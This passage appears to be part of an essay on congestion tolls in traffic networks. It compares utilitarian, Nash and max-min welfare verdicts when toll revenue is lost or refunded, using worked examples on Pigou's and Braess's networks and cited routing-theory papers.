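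### Reservation costs in the Zurich formulas

*Invariant Price of Anarchy* assumes large reservation costs for Zurich but doesn't state their values, and its formulas use them in different ways. The ratios subtract the group's average cost from one traveller's reservation cost, which gives an average saving per traveller. In the formulas for the optimum, the utilitarian and max-min versions count the reservation cost once for every link, while the Nash version subtracts the group's total cost from a single reservation cost. If 5,000 commuters each bear a cost of 10 francs, the Nash version subtracts 50,000 francs from one commuter's reservation cost, unless the symbol there stands for the whole group's reservation cost.

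The placement changes only the size of the utilitarian ratio, but under Nash welfare it can also change which pattern is best.

A further problem with max-min welfare is that the paper identifies the worst-off group in two different ways. The ratio uses the group with the lowest average saving, while the printed search steps help the group with the highest average cost. On Pigou's roads without a toll, the low-value class has the lowest saving (1 against 3) and the high-value class has the highest cost (3 against 1). A search based on cost would therefore reserve the narrow road for the high-value class. The smallest saving would stay at 1, and the max-min ratio would be 1 instead of 1.5.

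The researchers' code may differ from the procedure they printed, because the printed update step would lose some of the trips in each round, which a working program could hardly do. Until someone checks the code, it is hard to know how much the gap between the utilitarian and max-min peaks depends on the welfare functions and how much on the reservation costs.

### When the payments are lost

Transport economists usually leave tolls out of total cost because the money a driver pays goes to someone else. *When Efficiency meets Equity in Congestion Pricing and Revenue Refunding Schemes* (Jalota, Solovey and colleagues, 2021) does the same, defining total cost as travel time weighted by each group's value of time. The tolls are returned as refunds.

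Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2005), in *How Much Can Taxes Help Selfish Routing?*, consider the opposite case, in which tolls cannot be refunded. Refunds may cost too much to organise, or the "toll" may be something other than money, such as a deliberate delay at a barrier. They ask whether a toll can still reduce drivers' total cost, including the tolls themselves.

On a large class of networks, tolls equal to the external cost don't leave drivers better off when the toll counts as part of their cost. The theorem covers identical drivers with one origin and one destination, and travel times of the form ax^p + b with the same power p on every road, which includes straight lines and the usual BPR function. For BPR roads, a rule that O'Hare and colleagues found shows why. A driver's time plus toll is the marginal time, which equals the ordinary travel time at 1.495 times the flow. Each driver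 therefore bears the same cost as with no tolls and 49.5 per cent more traffic, and more traffic never makes the trip quicker.

Suppose a BPR road with a free-flow time of 10 minutes runs beside a road that always takes 15, and demand equals the BPR road's capacity. Without tolls, every trip takes 11.5 minutes. The ideal toll, worth 4 minutes, cuts the average trip to 11.39 minutes but raises each driver's time and toll together to the equivalent of 15 minutes. If the revenue benefits no one, each driver is 3.5 minutes worse off, even though the average trip is 0.11 minutes shorter.

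Other tolls can help even if the money is lost. On Braess's network, a toll worth half an hour on the new link keeps everyone off it. Trips take 1.5 hours instead of 2, and nobody pays anything. Tolls equal to the external cost produce the same traffic, but each driver pays the equivalent of half an hour, so time and tolls together still come to 2 hours. Cole and colleagues prove that when travel times are straight-line functions of traffic, no toll whose revenue is lost does better than closing the right set of roads, and the gain is never more than a factor of 4/3. With steeper functions, tolls can do far better than closures.

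These results assume identical drivers, and they change when drivers value time differently. If everyone on Pigou's roads valued time equally, a toll worth 30 minutes would leave each driver with a total cost equivalent to an hour, the same as without it. With two classes, the toll of 0.5 raises the average saving from 2 to 2.5 even if the revenue benefits no one, because it deters the travellers who value time less and costs the others little. But the range of tolls that help is narrow. A toll of 1.5, the external cost in money at the optimum, produces the same traffic as the toll of 0.5 but leaves both classes only as well off as they were with no toll.

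In *Pricing Network Edges for Heterogeneous Selfish Users*, Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2003) study when tolls can minimise total travel time while keeping the combined cost of time and tolls to drivers within a fixed multiple of the cost of the time alone. They prove that, for a given population of drivers, a single multiple works on every network only if sensitivity to money grows without limit, and fast enough, towards the most price-sensitive travellers. No population with a finite number of classes meets this condition.

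The road that takes x^100 hours shows the difficulty. The planner wants only 4.5 per cent of drivers to leave it. Those who stay need about 36 seconds, so the toll has to be worth more than 59 minutes to those who leave. If they all come from a class that makes up a tenth of the population, the rest of that class pays the toll, and every member bears the equivalent of an hour in travel time or toll. That alone averages 6 minutes per driver across the population, although the average trip takes 3.3 minutes. As the exponent grows, the average trip time approaches zero, but the 6 minutes remain.

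Counting tolls as lost is therefore reasonable for some schemes, but it is separate from the choice of welfare function. The utilitarian verdict against the toll of 4 depends on counting tolls this way. If the city returned the revenue, the payments would cancel out of the sum of savings, and the verdict would depend only on how the toll changed the two travellers' routes.

### What refunds do to the ratio

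A refund has to reach the right people, and when travellers value time differently, Cole and colleagues note, different people need different refunds. Jalota and colleagues build on a formula from earlier work that always makes this possible if the toll lowers total cost in money. Each group's refund has two parts:

refund per traveller = (time and toll cost with the toll − cost without it) + share of the total saving in travel cost.

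The first part of the refund returns every group to its cost before the toll, and the second part divides what is left. The refunds add up to the revenue because travellers' total cost with the toll is their travel cost plus the revenue.

On Pigou's roads the toll of 0.5 cuts the average travel cost from 2 to 1.25, which leaves 0.75 per traveller to share. Low-value travellers bear the same cost as before the toll, so they receive 0.75 each. High-value travellers bear 1 less, so their refund is −1 + 0.75 = −0.25, and they pay another 0.25 on top of the toll. Everyone ends up 0.75 better off than without the toll.

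| What happens to the toll revenue | Low-value class saves | High-value class saves | Utilitarian ratio | Nash ratio | Max-min ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | 1 | 4 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.5 |
| Everyone gets an equal refund | 1.25 | 4.25 | 1 | 0.94 | 1.2 |
| Everyone gains equally | 1.75 | 3.75 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The benchmark is again the best traffic pattern on the roads without tolls. Traffic is the same in all three rows, so the differences within each column come entirely from how welfare is measured.

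Some ratios fall below 1 because payments can produce savings that rerouting alone can't, such as a saving of 1.75 for the low-value class. For a consistent comparison, the optimum must also allow payments. The total saving is then highest when the high-value class has the narrow road, and a planner can divide that saving in any proportion, so all three planners would choose that traffic. The Nash and max-min planners would give each class a saving of 2.75, while the utilitarian planner is indifferent to how the total is divided. Once payments are possible, the choice of welfare function affects who gets the money but not who takes which road.

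Jalota and colleagues also measure the effect on inequality, using each group's income minus a small multiple of its travel cost, with tolls and refunds included. If every traveller gets the same share of the total saving, everyone's income by this measure rises by the same amount compared with the untolled equilibrium, so inequality can't increase. When everyone makes the same trip and values time in proportion to income, inequality is also no higher than it was before anyone travelled. They cite an earlier theorem showing that any toll in this setting makes inequality worse if there are no refunds.

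The result is weaker when groups of drivers make different trips. In one of their examples, rich drivers have one road, which takes half an hour, and poor drivers elsewhere have Pigou's two roads. If no group may end up worse off, tolls on the rich drivers can't pay for refunds to the poor ones. Even with ideal tolls and full refunds, the poor drivers bear the equivalent of 45 minutes on average, compared with 30 for the rich drivers, so travel still takes a larger share of their income.

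Such refunds require the planner to know each group's income, value of time and route options. Jalota and colleagues present their results as the limit of what a planner with full information could achieve. A planner who knew all this could also compare travellers in a common unit, and so would have less need of Nash welfare, which Hall and colleagues recommend for transport when travellers' values of time differ and the planner can't verify them.

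### A toll on which the measures really disagree

The three measures can still lead to opposite verdicts when the accounting is the same for all of them. An example is the pair of roads where the wide road takes 1/2 + y/2 hours when a share y of travellers use it, with the same two classes and reference costs. Pigou's roads can't show this, because no trip on them ever takes longer than an hour. Without a toll, every trip in the example takes 40 minutes. A toll of 0.25 on the narrow road leaves only the high-value class there, with trips of 30 minutes, and the low-value class takes 45 minutes on the wide road.

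| | Low-value class saves | High-value class saves | Average | Geometric mean | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No toll | 1.333 | 4 | 2.667 | 2.309 | 1.333 |
| Toll of 0.25, revenue lost | 1.25 | 4.25 | 2.75 | 2.305 | 1.25 |
| Toll of 0.25, equal refund | 1.375 | 4.375 | 2.875 | 2.453 | 1.375 |

If the revenue is lost, the utilitarian planner approves of the toll and the other two reject it. The benchmark does not affect these verdicts, because the table compares the savings directly. The high-value class gains three times as much as the low-value class loses, so the sum of the savings rises. The Nash planner multiplies the savings, and the product falls because the low-value class loses 6.25 per cent while the high-value class gains 6.25 per cent, and 0.9375 × 1.0625 is just under 1. The Nash planner would also reject every other toll on this road.

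If the city refunds the revenue in equal shares, both classes are better off than without the toll, and all three planners approve. The utilitarian planner would approve even if the city wasted all the revenue. The Nash planner requires about 3 per cent of it to be returned in equal shares, and the max-min planner requires two thirds, so a system that spent more than a third of its revenue on cameras and billing would fail the max-min test.
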